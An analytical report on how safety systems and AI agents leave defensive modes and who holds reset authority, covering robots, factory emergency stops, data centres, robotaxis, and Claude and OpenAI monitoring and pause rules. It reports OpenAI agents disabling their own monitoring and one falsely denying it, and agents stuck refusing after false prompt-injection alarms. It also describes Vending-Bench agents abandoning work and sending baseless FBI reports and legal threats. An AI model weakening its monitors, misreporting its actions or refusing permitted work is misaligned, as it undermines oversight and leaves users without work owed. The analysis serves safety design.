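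The system returns control based on the aircraft's path, not the pilot's state. In the 2016 case, the pilot woke up and took the controls without realising what had happened, according to Asia Times. That is a poor handover, but a confused pilot has some time while the aircraft is climbing, and the system can intervene again if the aircraft starts another dive. Returning control this way would be much riskier if the system switched itself off after one rescue.

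*Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that passes control in the other direction, from a human supervisor to a robot. It does check whether the robot is ready. The robot regains control when its proposed action agrees with the supervisor's and its estimated risk of failing the task drops below a second threshold. In a study, ten people supervised simulated robots while doing a memory task, and they did better at both jobs than with the next-best methods. But the estimate covers only the risk of failing the task, so the robot would still need separate protection against hurting someone.

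### Restoring autonomy in steps

Control can return in stages. *Managed Autonomy at Runtime* (Ramaswamy and Wang, 2026) proposes five "gears" that determine what an agent may do, including gears for observing, suggesting, planning and executing. Four separate governance states, from "stable" to "regulated", determine how much autonomy the system as a whole has.

After a fault, a robot arm could regain control in stages. It might first only observe, comparing its predictions with what its sensors measure. Then it could suggest movements for something else to check, and only later carry them out. Each stage provides evidence about whether the next one is safe.

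Ramaswamy and Wang tested their system on three simulated robot arms in an assembly cell. They based the size of the faults on measurements by NIST, the US standards institute, of how a robot arm loses accuracy as it degrades. Over 10,000 randomised episodes, the system detected 99.6% of the anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, and it detected them 3.5 times as fast.

The detection results are mostly relevant to entering a defensive mode. They provide little evidence that stepwise return works. Showing that would require measurements such as the time to regain full autonomy and the number of relapses. The comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because the baseline misses 98% of anomalies.

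### Steering back to familiar conditions

When a robot enters a defensive mode because its surroundings look unfamiliar, moving until they look familiar again is sometimes better than waiting.

*InFeR* (2025) describes how a robot that navigates by camera can recover from an unfamiliar view and return to normal control. When the view differs too much from its training data, the robot identifies which parts of the image (left, centre or right) are unfamiliar. It then turns away from them or backs up through places known to be safe. Once the view is familiar, the learned policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) takes over again. After a set number of failed attempts, the robot stops and asks a person for help.

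The same policy may drive the robot straight back to the same spot. Turning reduces this risk because the policy starts again from a different view and may choose another route. If the only route has changed permanently, turning won't help, but the limit on attempts prevents the cycle from repeating endlessly.

*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that tries increasingly strong responses, much as a spacecraft's computer does. The robot first pauses for a few seconds, which is enough if, say, a person was just walking past. If that fails, it makes a small random movement to get out of a bad position. If that also fails, it abandons the attempt and starts again from a position similar to those that have led to success before.

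The robot in *Dreaming the Unseen* (2026) keeps working when someone moves an object during the task. It shifts its hand by the same amount, then acts on predicted images because the real ones would disrupt its policy. It goes back to real images when a measure of the mismatch falls below a threshold. This avoids a delay, but predictions usually get worse the longer a robot relies on them, so a second change in the scene could be dangerous.

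A familiar scene also doesn't guarantee that the robot can finish its task. *Recova* (2026) uses a vision-language model to determine separately whether to intervene, whether the scene is back in order, and whether the task is complete.

### What needs updating at the handover

When the normal controller takes over again, its plan may be out of date. Suppose a robot arm receives its commands in two-second batches, and an alarm stops it half a second into a batch. The arm was reaching for a part on a conveyor belt moving at 10 centimetres per second. After a five-second pause, the part is half a metre further along, and the remaining 1.5 seconds of commands will send the arm to the wrong place, where somebody's hand might now be.

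*Physical AI* recommends giving each batch of commands an expiry time. The robot must discard an expired batch or check it again before using it. A robot that restarts from saved data also needs fresh observations of itself and its surroundings before it reuses a plan.

Resuming the old plan can do harm even if nothing has moved during the pause. In an example from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a robot is lowering a filter into a cup when one edge of the filter's support ring slips below the rim. Continuing downwards could wedge the ring in place. The system instead pauses all pending commands and reviews what has happened since the last moment it had verified as normal. The robot then lifts the ring, realigns it and lowers it again.

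The controller's stored state can also be out of date. If the controller has an integral term, that term can keep accumulating error while another controller is active, which is called integrator windup, and the first controller can then overcorrect when it resumes. Many learned policies take recent images and actions as input, and after a takeover these include actions that the policy didn't output.

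The simplest fix is to clear this memory, as *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, does in its tests. It puts a policy into a disturbed situation halfway through a task, with a fresh history and the original instruction, and measures whether the policy can finish. This tests recovery well, but not whether a policy that kept its old history would be misled.

A robot that forgets everything may also repeat a step, for example by adding a second dose of detergent. Robots should probably keep a record of completed steps but check each one against fresh observations, and discard any commands that were still waiting.

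### Cars that stop safely and stay there

In the Simplex literature, a stop can count as complete success. The 2021 paper calls a plan "permanently safe" if the machine stays within its safety limits while following the plan and then repeating the last command forever. A plan for a car to pull over and never move again meets this definition. So does a plan to stop in the middle of a junction, unless the designers have listed blocking the junction as a violation.

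The San Francisco blackout and the Wuhan outage showed how this can affect other road users, and similar problems have continued on a smaller scale. Waymo's cars operate in 15 US cities and keep encountering situations for which they have no prepared response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes two cars that stayed at an intersection for 50 minutes, until a driver stuck behind them called the police.

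Waiting can also drain the battery a car needs to leave. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. Trock (2026) adds in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the cars had been idling in holiday gridlock and that the blockage lasted for hours. The cars may not have been in a defensive mode, but a car that waits in one with its computers running also drains its battery. Once the battery is empty, the car can't respond to an all-clear by driving away, and somebody has to tow it.

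Making the cars quicker to move would have its own dangers, since some have kept going when they should have waited. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and intersections where police direct traffic by hand. California had banned them from freeways earlier that month, after incidents that included a car trying to drive past a rolling police roadblock.

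A better option may be to change what counts as a safe stop. If the designers add "not in a junction" and "not in front of a fire station" to the car's safety limits, the baseline controller has to drive the car out of those places before stopping it. The car can then wait much longer without doing harm. But this controller must be able to steer through traffic, possibly with a damaged sensor, so it is much harder to verify than one that only brakes.

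## Who is allowed to end the mode

A robotaxi that stops in a better place can wait longer, but a person or component still has to decide when the wait is over. Whoever or whatever is allowed to clear the alarm has the reset authority. A reset clears the alarm and permits a restart, which is the separate act of resuming work. Factory machines have had to keep resets and restarts separate because people work within reach of the machines.

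### Emergency stops on machines

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), also known as ISO 13850, is the international standard for emergency stops, such as the red buttons on industrial machines. (A companion standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical side.) A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and people should be able to press the button without first weighing the consequences. Ending the stop takes more effort:

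- The stop stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and start commands have no effect before then.
- The reset has to be an intentional human action on the device itself, such as unlatching the button.
- The reset must not start the machine.

According to IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, the standard also requires a machine's instructions to tell people to inspect the machine and find out why somebody pressed the button before they release it.

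Suppose a worker presses the emergency stop button because a colleague's sleeve has caught in a conveyor. They free the sleeve, and someone releases the button. If releasing the button also restarted the belt, it could start while the colleague was still leaning over it. A separate start command gives everyone a moment to look and step back.

These rules require a human to do the reset, but they don't specify which human. IDEC points out that the standard doesn't require any protection against unintended resets, which are dangerous when several people are inside a machine for maintenance. Factories used to rely on buttons that only a key could release, but the standard now discourages these because someone who hits the button in a hurry could injure a hand on a key left in it. IDEC suggests padlocks instead. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the pressed button and keeps the key, so nobody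 can restart the machine until the last worker has come out. This gives control of the reset to the people who would be hurt if it happened too early.

Some safeguards also stop a machine without anyone pressing a button. A light curtain stops a machine when a hand breaks its beam, which may happen hundreds of times in a shift. The stop has to last until it is safe to restart, but a manual reset is compulsory only if the risk assessment calls for one, which depends largely on what the sensor can detect. If the opening is too small for a whole person, a clear beam means no hand is in the way, and the machine can reasonably resume by itself. If someone could walk through the curtain and stand behind it, a clear beam doesn't show that the danger zone is empty, so a person has to look first. Similarly, the 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, allows a protective stop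 to reset automatically but requires a person to reset an emergency stop.

In practice, the machine's builder makes this choice. Phoenix Contact, which sells safety controllers, provides software that can block a restart after someone releases the emergency stop. The company leaves the builder to plan the restart based on a risk analysis, which may require an extra start step after the reset.

### Data centres that stayed on backup power

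Manual release can keep a system in its defensive mode long after the danger has passed. On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a power line in the Virginia utility Dominion's area. Automatic reclosers at both ends of the line tried to restore power, but the fault was permanent. The initial fault and the retries caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains how the dips affected nearby data centres.

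Some of these data centres count dips and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute, staying on it until people reconnect them by hand. A presentation by NERC (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". In the event it describes, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 of the roughly 1,500 megawatts of demand lost in total left the grid at that moment. The grid's frequency returned to normal in about four minutes, but the 1,260 megawatts did not return for hours.

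Both rules were sensible. The reclosers tested whether the fault had cleared, and the data centres protected their equipment from an unstable supply. But the data centres counted each failed test as another dip, so repeated attempts to restore power led them to disconnect from the grid. NERC now advises grid engineers to consider this interaction when they set up reclosers.

A battery system without the counting rule typically takes over during a voltage dip and automatically returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, often within milliseconds. With systems that use a flywheel and a diesel engine, the load must usually be transferred back manually. Both kinds were on the grid that evening, so release rules can differ widely even among systems that protect similar equipment from the same danger.

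Operators had to bring the voltage down, but NERC found no significant problems on the grid. Manual release also has an advantage, because 1,260 megawatts returning at once would have been another shock. A data centre can measure whether its own supply is steady, but not how many others are about to reconnect. NERC therefore recommends that grid operators agree limits with large customers on how fast they return, which gives the operator a say in the restart while the customer still decides when its own emergency is over.

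A larger event followed two years later, with a loss of about 3,800 megawatts (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). PJM, the regional grid operator, says it was its largest event of this kind. The first data centres to disconnect raised the voltage, which pushed about 1,100 megawatts more onto backup power. But according to Dominion's preliminary findings, customers moved the load back within 30 minutes, so even a larger event need not lead to hours on backup power. NERC must file its first standards for such customers by the end of 2026. Minimum requirements for staying connected during a voltage dip will probably follow in 2027, and a draft also covers how quickly demand should recover after a fault.

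### Release rules in Claude products

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally starts interactive sessions in "auto mode", in which a second model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's riskier actions. If that model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the user has to approve actions again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt.

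That one approval both lets the action run and ends the defensive mode. A user who looks only at the command on the screen may not consider the blocks that caused the pause. On a factory machine, finding the cause, resetting the stop and starting the machine would be three separate steps. The single approval is quicker, and the risk is limited because the classifier resumes checking later actions.

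In a non-interactive run with no way to request permission, the blocked action still doesn't run after the third block, but the agent carries on with the rest of its work. Nobody has lifted the restriction, and the agent isn't stuck as long as it can make progress without that action.

Users can also set boundaries in ordinary language, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The boundary holds until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent concludes that the review has happened. But the classifier finds the boundary by rereading the conversation before each decision, and the harness compresses long conversations. If compression removes the message, the boundary ends prematurely, without anyone having decided to lift it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the software stores separately, for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

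A user's approval has to be specific to clear a block. For a force push (a command that overwrites shared history), the user has to name the branch as well as say "You can force-push", and the approval normally covers only that one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user writes in the conversation, and the user has to leave auto mode to run the command.

Several of Claude Code's rules protect the reset authority. By default, the classifier blocks the agent from sending keystrokes to its own interface, where it might answer a permission prompt, and from editing its own session records. Claude Code also leaves tool results out of its own requests to the classifier, so a false claim of user approval on a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

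Claude's chat products have another defensive mode. Safety classifiers check everything that Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 read, including files and search results. When they flag a request about a topic such as offensive hacking, a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user switches back. The switch back may not last, because the flagged text is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifiers again. Editing the earlier message often helps. Users can also choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models.

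The user here is allowed to restart the stronger model but has no control over the alarm. Switching back immediately is therefore fairly safe because the detector is still active, as it is after an early return in a Simplex system. But the lack of control also makes a false alarm hard to escape if the user doesn't know which passage caused it, particularly when the passage came from a web search rather than from the user.

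### Release rules at OpenAI

OpenAI monitors its Astra models for signs that an agent has misread its instructions about something consequential, such as deleting data. When the monitor pauses a conversation, the user can read the findings, compare them with what the agent did, and let the agent continue. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, users who can't tell whether continuing is appropriate should leave the task stopped. The monitor stays on after the user resumes the conversation and can pause it again.

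Some conversations on mobile devices or under special privacy settings have no release, and neither do any that the monitor stops in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells API developers not to retry a stopped task automatically, and to show the case to the person responsible for it. A flag is a reason to review the agent's work, but it doesn't prove that the agent did anything wrong. Because the monitor runs alongside the agent, an action may be complete before the stop arrives, so the reviewer has to look for damage as well as decide what happens next.

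Permanently ending the conversation avoids the risk that a program will approve its own release, but a false alarm then destroys the agent's progress, which could be hours of work. A developer can presumably start the task again in a new conversation, so the stop mainly ensures that the task gets a fresh context and, if the developer follows the advice, that a person looks at the old conversation.

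OpenAI's response to suspected hacking uses a timer. If suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, the company can temporarily revoke API access to its more capable models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions a seven-day period, and customers who want access back sooner can contact support. If a customer gives each of its users an identifier, OpenAI can restrict a single user after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation.

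A block that expires after a week limits how much harm a persistent attacker can do per month and how long a mistaken block lasts. Its expiry is poor evidence that the danger has passed, since an attacker can wait. Seven days is a long time for a security team in the middle of an incident, so for them the speed of the appeal matters much more than the length of the timer.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes an extra automated check that can delay a response. If the check finds that the model can respond safely, the response continues without any action by the user or anyone else.

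| Defensive mode | What ends it | Who has the reset authority |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code pauses auto mode | Approval of the action in the prompt | User |
| Claude chat moves to a weaker model | Switching back, though the alarm may recur | User for the model, classifier for the alarm |
| OpenAI pauses an Astra chat | Review of the findings and a decision to continue | User |
| OpenAI stops an Astra conversation in the API | No general way to resume it | Nobody |
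| OpenAI revokes API access over suspected hacking | End of the set period, or an earlier decision by support | OpenAI |
| OpenAI delays a response for an extra check | The check passes | Automated check |

Most of the differences can be explained by who would be harmed if the mode ended too early. If an agent might delete the user's files, the user can decide whether to accept the risk, like the worker with a padlock. But it would make little sense to let a user who might be attacking someone else end the mode, because the potential victims have no say in that decision.

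### Letting the agent clear its own alarm

None of these products gives the working agent reset authority. Doing so would have advantages, since an agent has often read more of the relevant material than anyone else, is available at any hour, and can check a suspicious file in seconds.

An agent that decides when to end its own emergency mode relies on the same judgement that the alarm has called into question. If a planted instruction is influencing the agent, it may also influence the agent's assessment of whether the instruction is dangerous. Even without an attack, an agent trained to finish tasks may favour whatever reading of the evidence lets it continue. The Curiosity rover had a much simpler version of this problem when its faulty software kept restarting the watchdog timer's countdown.

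Two incidents that OpenAI reported in October 2026 suggest that this is a practical concern. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off alerts to the company's security team because of an earlier instruction about not sending messages. Another removed a monitoring component while moving a program to a new system and falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

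Neither agent was leaving a defensive mode, and two incidents don't show how often agents behave this way. But an agent that decides whether its exit condition is met has to make a similar judgement about what its instructions permit, and both of these agents misjudged in the direction that made their tasks easier. The false denial also matters because a person who relies on the agent's account of an alarm may approve a release based on false information, so reviewers need records the agent can't alter.

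This is an argument against letting the agent decide, but it doesn't rule out automatic release. A timer, a fixed test or a separate model can end the mode without relying on the agent's judgment. The separate model may make the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if it reads the same planted text.

### How well people review an agent's actions

The usual alternative is to ask a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that tested how well this works. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a special test environment. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (The command never ran.)

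Of 1,053 testers who were each shown a dangerous command, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

The testers caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of them, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

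Some caution is reasonable because Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing of their own to lose. The 89% covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would score 100%, so the figure can't be used to estimate how often auto mode would cause lingering.

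Still, the gap is very large, and usage data suggest that people often approve prompts out of habit. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, which is a premature exit by the user. Frequent requests for approval can therefore remove the protection they are meant to provide.

People seem to pay more attention when decisions are larger and less frequent. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, because a user may just want a different design. But a plan at least gives the person something to evaluate, while a single command late in a long session looks much like the 50 before it.

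The study measured approval of single commands during normal work. A reset after an alarm is rarer and more conspicuous, so reviewers who know an alarm has gone off may well do better than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is consistent with its results only if that review is more careful than clicking through prompts.

### When nobody can answer in time

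If a human must end the mode, someone also has to be available to do it. Waymo had too few people during the San Francisco blackout, and spacecraft have a similar problem because of distance and limited antenna time.

A queue for human review can form quickly. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each agent raises an alarm once every 50 hours, and a person needs six minutes to review an alarm. That makes 20 alarms an hour, or two hours of work, so two reviewers could just keep up and three would have some slack. If a faulty update then sets off an alarm in all 1,000 agents at once, the reviews take 100 hours of work, and even with ten reviewers the last agent waits ten hours. A company that hires enough reviewers for the average load will have far too few when many alarms share a cause, and tired reviewers with a long queue are likely to start approving everything.

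(For alarms with a shared cause, one person could investigate the cause and release the whole group. This is much faster, but a mistake then affects every agent at the same time.)

Automatic release is easiest to justify when the operator can't act and the defensive mode can't last. Auto GCAS can't keep an F-16 climbing forever, so it has to return control even if the pilot is unconscious and can't confirm that the aircraft is safe. A data centre's battery system can't wait hours for an engineer, because its batteries last only long enough to start a generator. Both systems end the mode based on a physical measurement, the aircraft's path or the grid's voltage, and both can take over again if the danger returns.

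Ending the mode is less urgent for an agent that runs overnight. If the agent stops at 2 a.m. and its user wakes at 7, the user usually loses five hours of work, which the company may gladly accept to avoid a deleted database. The company can often prevent most of that loss by letting the agent continue with unrelated tasks, as Claude Code does when there is nobody to ask.

When no human is present, people can keep the authority to end the mode by deciding in advance which test the agent must pass and which actions passing it allows, and by storing both where the agent can't change them. But they lose the chance to notice something the test doesn't cover, as SOHO's controllers could have done by checking the gyroscope.

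### A scheme graded by severity and reversibility

The following scheme combines these rules and cases, and no standards body or company has adopted it. It sorts releases by the harm that would follow if the alarm was right and the system left the mode too early.

| Harm from a premature exit | Example | Who may end the mode | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible | Editing files that have a saved earlier version | The harness, automatically | A fixed test passes; the number of automatic releases is limited |
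| Minor but irreversible | Sending a routine email | A separate automated check, or the user if the check fails | The check compares the action with the user's instructions and ignores the agent's arguments |
| Serious but reversible | Changing settings on a live service | A separate automated check, with notice to a person who can stop the agent again | Someone has tested the way to undo the change; a probation period follows |
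| Serious and irreversible | Deleting the only copy of a customer database | A named person | The person has seen the cause of the alarm; the restart is a separate step |

Suppose a coding agent finds a suspicious instruction in a file and enters its defensive mode. The harness could restore its permission to edit files soon after a fixed test confirms that the instruction is no longer in the agent's context. Permission to change a live service would return later, with closer monitoring, and permission to delete the database would return only when the responsible engineer grants it. The agent could then do most of its work while the engineer decides whether to allow deletion.

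The developers have to assign actions to rows before any alarm occurs. If the agent assigned them during an alarm, it could call a deletion reversible because it believed a backup existed.

Three situations need different treatment. If the alarm concerns the agent's own conduct, such as an attempt to disable monitoring, someone outside the run should decide, however small the next action is, because a small permission may be all the agent needs to remove another safeguard. Repeated relapses should move a case down the table, just as a recloser eventually locks out. If the defensive mode is itself dangerous and nobody can respond, as with an aircraft in an automatic climb, the exit may have to depend on an automatic test even when the risk is serious and irreversible. That test should meet the standard of Auto GCAS, which measures the danger directly and stays ready to intervene again.

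The scheme's weakest part is probably the named person in the last row. Anthropic's experiment gives little reason to trust a tired reviewer who sees only a command and an approve button. Sending people only the few cases that need them would help, as would showing them what set off the alarm, what has changed since, and what the agent will do first if they let it restart.

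## How language-model agents get stuck in defensive behaviour

An AI agent may keep refusing actions after an engineer lifts the block on them. Lifting the block changes a setting in the harness, but the model produces each step from its context, which still contains whatever set off the alarm and everything the model wrote in response. That text may make another refusal likely.

### The transcript as a sustaining loop

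Suppose a coding agent reads a file with a comment that looks like a planted instruction. It writes that someone may have tampered with the project, and it declines to run the tests. The user replies that the comment is an old joke. The loop could then work like this:

1. The harness adds the agent's warning and refusal to the transcript.
2. At the next step, the model reads the whole transcript again, including the comment, its own warning and the user's reply.
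3. The earlier refusal makes another refusal more likely.
4. The harness adds the new refusal to the transcript, and the cycle repeats.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 describe how a harness works. Step 3 needs evidence, and the strength of its effect matters a lot. As an invented example, suppose an agent wrongly refuses 5% of the time after a normal step but 90% of the time after a refusal. Each false alarm then lasts ten steps on average, and the agent spends a third of a long run refusing. If earlier refusals had no effect, it would refuse only 5% of the time. As in a metastable failure, most of the lost time comes from the loop rather than the triggers.

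### Errors that lead to more errors

The best measurements of step 3 cover mistakes rather than refusals. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time, but even the best of the seven in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

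One early mistake makes every later total wrong, so the team counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total. Accuracy still fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so the length of the transcript wasn't what lowered their accuracy. Planted errors still made them worse.

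Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely next piece of text, and a transcript full of mistakes most likely continues with another mistake. By the same logic, a transcript full of refusals should continue with a refusal. This inference is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it.

Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect, but telling the models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have learned to focus on solving the task instead of continuing the text, or they may have ignored the old answers, which their written reasoning never mentioned.

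Reasoning may not also protect agents from staying defensive for too long. In the sum task, a model can safely ignore whether its earlier answers were right, but a security warning from 50 steps ago may still be true. A careful model should therefore take the warning into account, and it is hard to judge whether it still applies. Trimming the transcript can remove a valid warning as easily as an outdated one.

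The type of task also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same family of models on a simple counter and found that they kept an accurate count where they had failed to keep a running sum. The counter only required adding one, which is much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total.

### What an earlier refusal does to the next answer

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, August 2026) includes a direct measurement of how refusing one request affects a model's response to the next. Jordan asked nine commercial models 60 questions that each called for a critical opinion, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. Before the question, the model had either refused an extreme request on an unrelated topic (a control condition) or answered a harmless factual question.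 The table compares both conditions with asking the question at the start of a conversation.

| Model | Change in compliance after an unrelated refusal (percentage points) | Change after a harmless exchange (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +16.8 | −18.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.7 | −6.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.3 | −3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −6.5 | −15.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −11.8 | −10.5 |
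| GPT-5 mini | −12.8 | −34.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −23.8 | −17.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −25.8 | −24.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −30.5 | −29.5 |

The unrelated refusal clearly lowered compliance on five models and raised it on two. (According to Jordan's summary, it lowered compliance on seven, but compliance barely changed on Opus 4.8 and the drop for Sonnet 5 could be chance.) Some drops were very large. Haiku 4.5 answered 31% of the questions when they came first and almost none after a refusal.

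But the harmless exchange lowered compliance on all nine models, and on GPT-5 mini it lowered it much more than the refusal did. Much of the apparent carry-over may therefore come from having any earlier exchange in the context. The two conditions also differed in topic, because only the harmless question was on the same topic as the main one.

A second set of questions gives better evidence that an earlier refusal itself makes a model less likely to comply. The set consists of borderline requests from public tests that each model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. A harmless earlier exchange made little difference to compliance, but an earlier refusal lowered it on all five models with at least 20 such requests. Jordan tried each request only once per condition, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

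Developers will have to measure this effect on their own models, because even its direction varies. They also can't tell from two-turn conversations how long it lasts. An agent might recover after one normal step, or its refusals might build up over hundreds of steps.

Carry-over can also be useful. Jordan cites earlier tests in which attacks succeeded 54.7% of the time overall but only 6.6% of the time when the model's first response was a refusal. Some of that gap probably exists because models refuse the most obvious attacks first. Still, if refusals had no effect on a model's later responses, a persistent attacker would get a fresh chance with each attempt.

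### Refusals and retries

An agent's harness can strengthen the loop by prompting the model again whenever it refuses. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) studied small open models that developers had trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or other tool result. This training uses examples of normal and malicious inputs to teach the model which instructions to ignore.

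The agents had at most ten steps for each of 97 tasks involving office work, banking, travel and Slack. Li and Zhao added harmless phrases that resembled attacks to about 30% of the tool results, so any defensive response to these phrases was a false alarm. The defences in the table are StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign.

| Model | Defence | Failed at the first step | Ran out of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
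| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1% | 49.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 99.0% |

Li and Zhao blame retry loops for the timeouts. When the model refuses, the harness treats the refusal as an error that another attempt might fix. The model refuses again for the same reason, and the loop continues until the agent runs out of steps.

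This is plausible, but the timeout figures can't confirm it. The completion and timeout rates add up to 100% for every model, so a timeout here just means that the agent didn't finish within ten steps. An agent that was slow or confused counts the same as one that kept refusing. Mistral already failed to finish half the tasks without any defence, which is the right comparison for its 99%. (The paper's abstract compares the 99% with 13%, a figure that belongs to Llama.)

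Many of the failures also can't be lingering defensiveness, because they happen at the first step. The agent has then seen only its instructions and the task, so no tool result could have made it defensive. With StruQ, most first-step failures were commands that the harness couldn't read, rather than refusals. SecAlign models did refuse at the first step, so they started some tasks in a defensive mode without a trigger.

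Agents often recovered from a bad first step. Llama with StruQ failed at the first step on 75 of the 97 tasks but completed 78, so it must have recovered from at least 56 of those failures. Mistral with SecAlign, by contrast, began 52 tasks with a valid action but completed only one task in total, so at least 51 runs went wrong after a good start.

Lingering is most likely in those 51 runs. Some of them may have failed because the agent read one of the added phrases and never returned to normal. But a ten-step run has about a 96% chance of containing such a phrase, so finding one in a failed run is only weak evidence that it caused the failure.

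Li and Zhao attribute the refusals to the models learning to react to suspicious words instead of actual danger. In a separate test, SecAlign made Llama 3 refuse 25% of harmless technical texts, up from none, while the share of attacks it refused fell from 83% to 27%. StruQ led to refusals of 70% of the harmless texts. If the models are reacting to words, an all-clear may not work, because the words stay in the context. An all-clear that quotes the suspicious passage could even trigger another refusal.

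Meta SecAlign shows that an agent can still work after defence training. Its timeout rate was only 1 percentage point above that of the undefended Llama 3, although the comparison is rough because Meta SecAlign runs on the newer Llama 3.1. It also refused fewer than 1% of harmless texts, but it refused only 68% of attacks, compared with 80% for its undefended version.

When an agent refuses, the harness needs to change something before retrying, because resending the same context with the refusal added is likely to produce another refusal. In Dubey's tests, retries worked far more often when the agent was told which check had failed.

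### A vending machine business that closed itself

The clearest case of an agent staying stuck comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which agents ran a vending machine business with $500 in starting money and a daily fee of $2. The agents ordered stock by email, and a second agent filled the machine.

The failures usually began with a small misunderstanding. A supplier gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. The attempt failed, but waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

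In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced a "critical system failure" and declared the business closed, although the simulation had no way to close it. When the daily fee continued, the agent reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness kept automatically prompting it to continue. At message 391, the agent replied that the business was dead and that any further message would get the same response. The run ended at message 1,076, and the agent never went back to work.

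This looks a lot like lingering, because the original problem was temporary, nobody was attacking the business, and the agent still had most of its money. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of its history, so the delivery emails would eventually have dropped out. Its refusals probably stayed in view, because each automatic reminder led to a new reply that treated the business as closed.

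An agent can recover from this state, as Gemini 2.0 Flash did in another run. At message 245, it declared that its business had failed and stopped doing anything useful. Hundreds of messages later, it was writing a story about itself in which the character checked its inbox. Around message 1,081, the agent noticed that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to fill the vending machine. It then had the machine filled and made some sales.

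The evidence that ended the false alarm had been in the agent's inbox all along, but the reminders to continue had not prompted it to look. A reminder to check the stock again might have been more useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake. It checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, then spent weeks sending the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats over goods it had already received.

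Long transcripts alone don't explain these failures. Across nine models, Backlund and Petersson found almost no relationship between the day an agent's transcript filled its memory and the day its sales stopped (a correlation of 0.17). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

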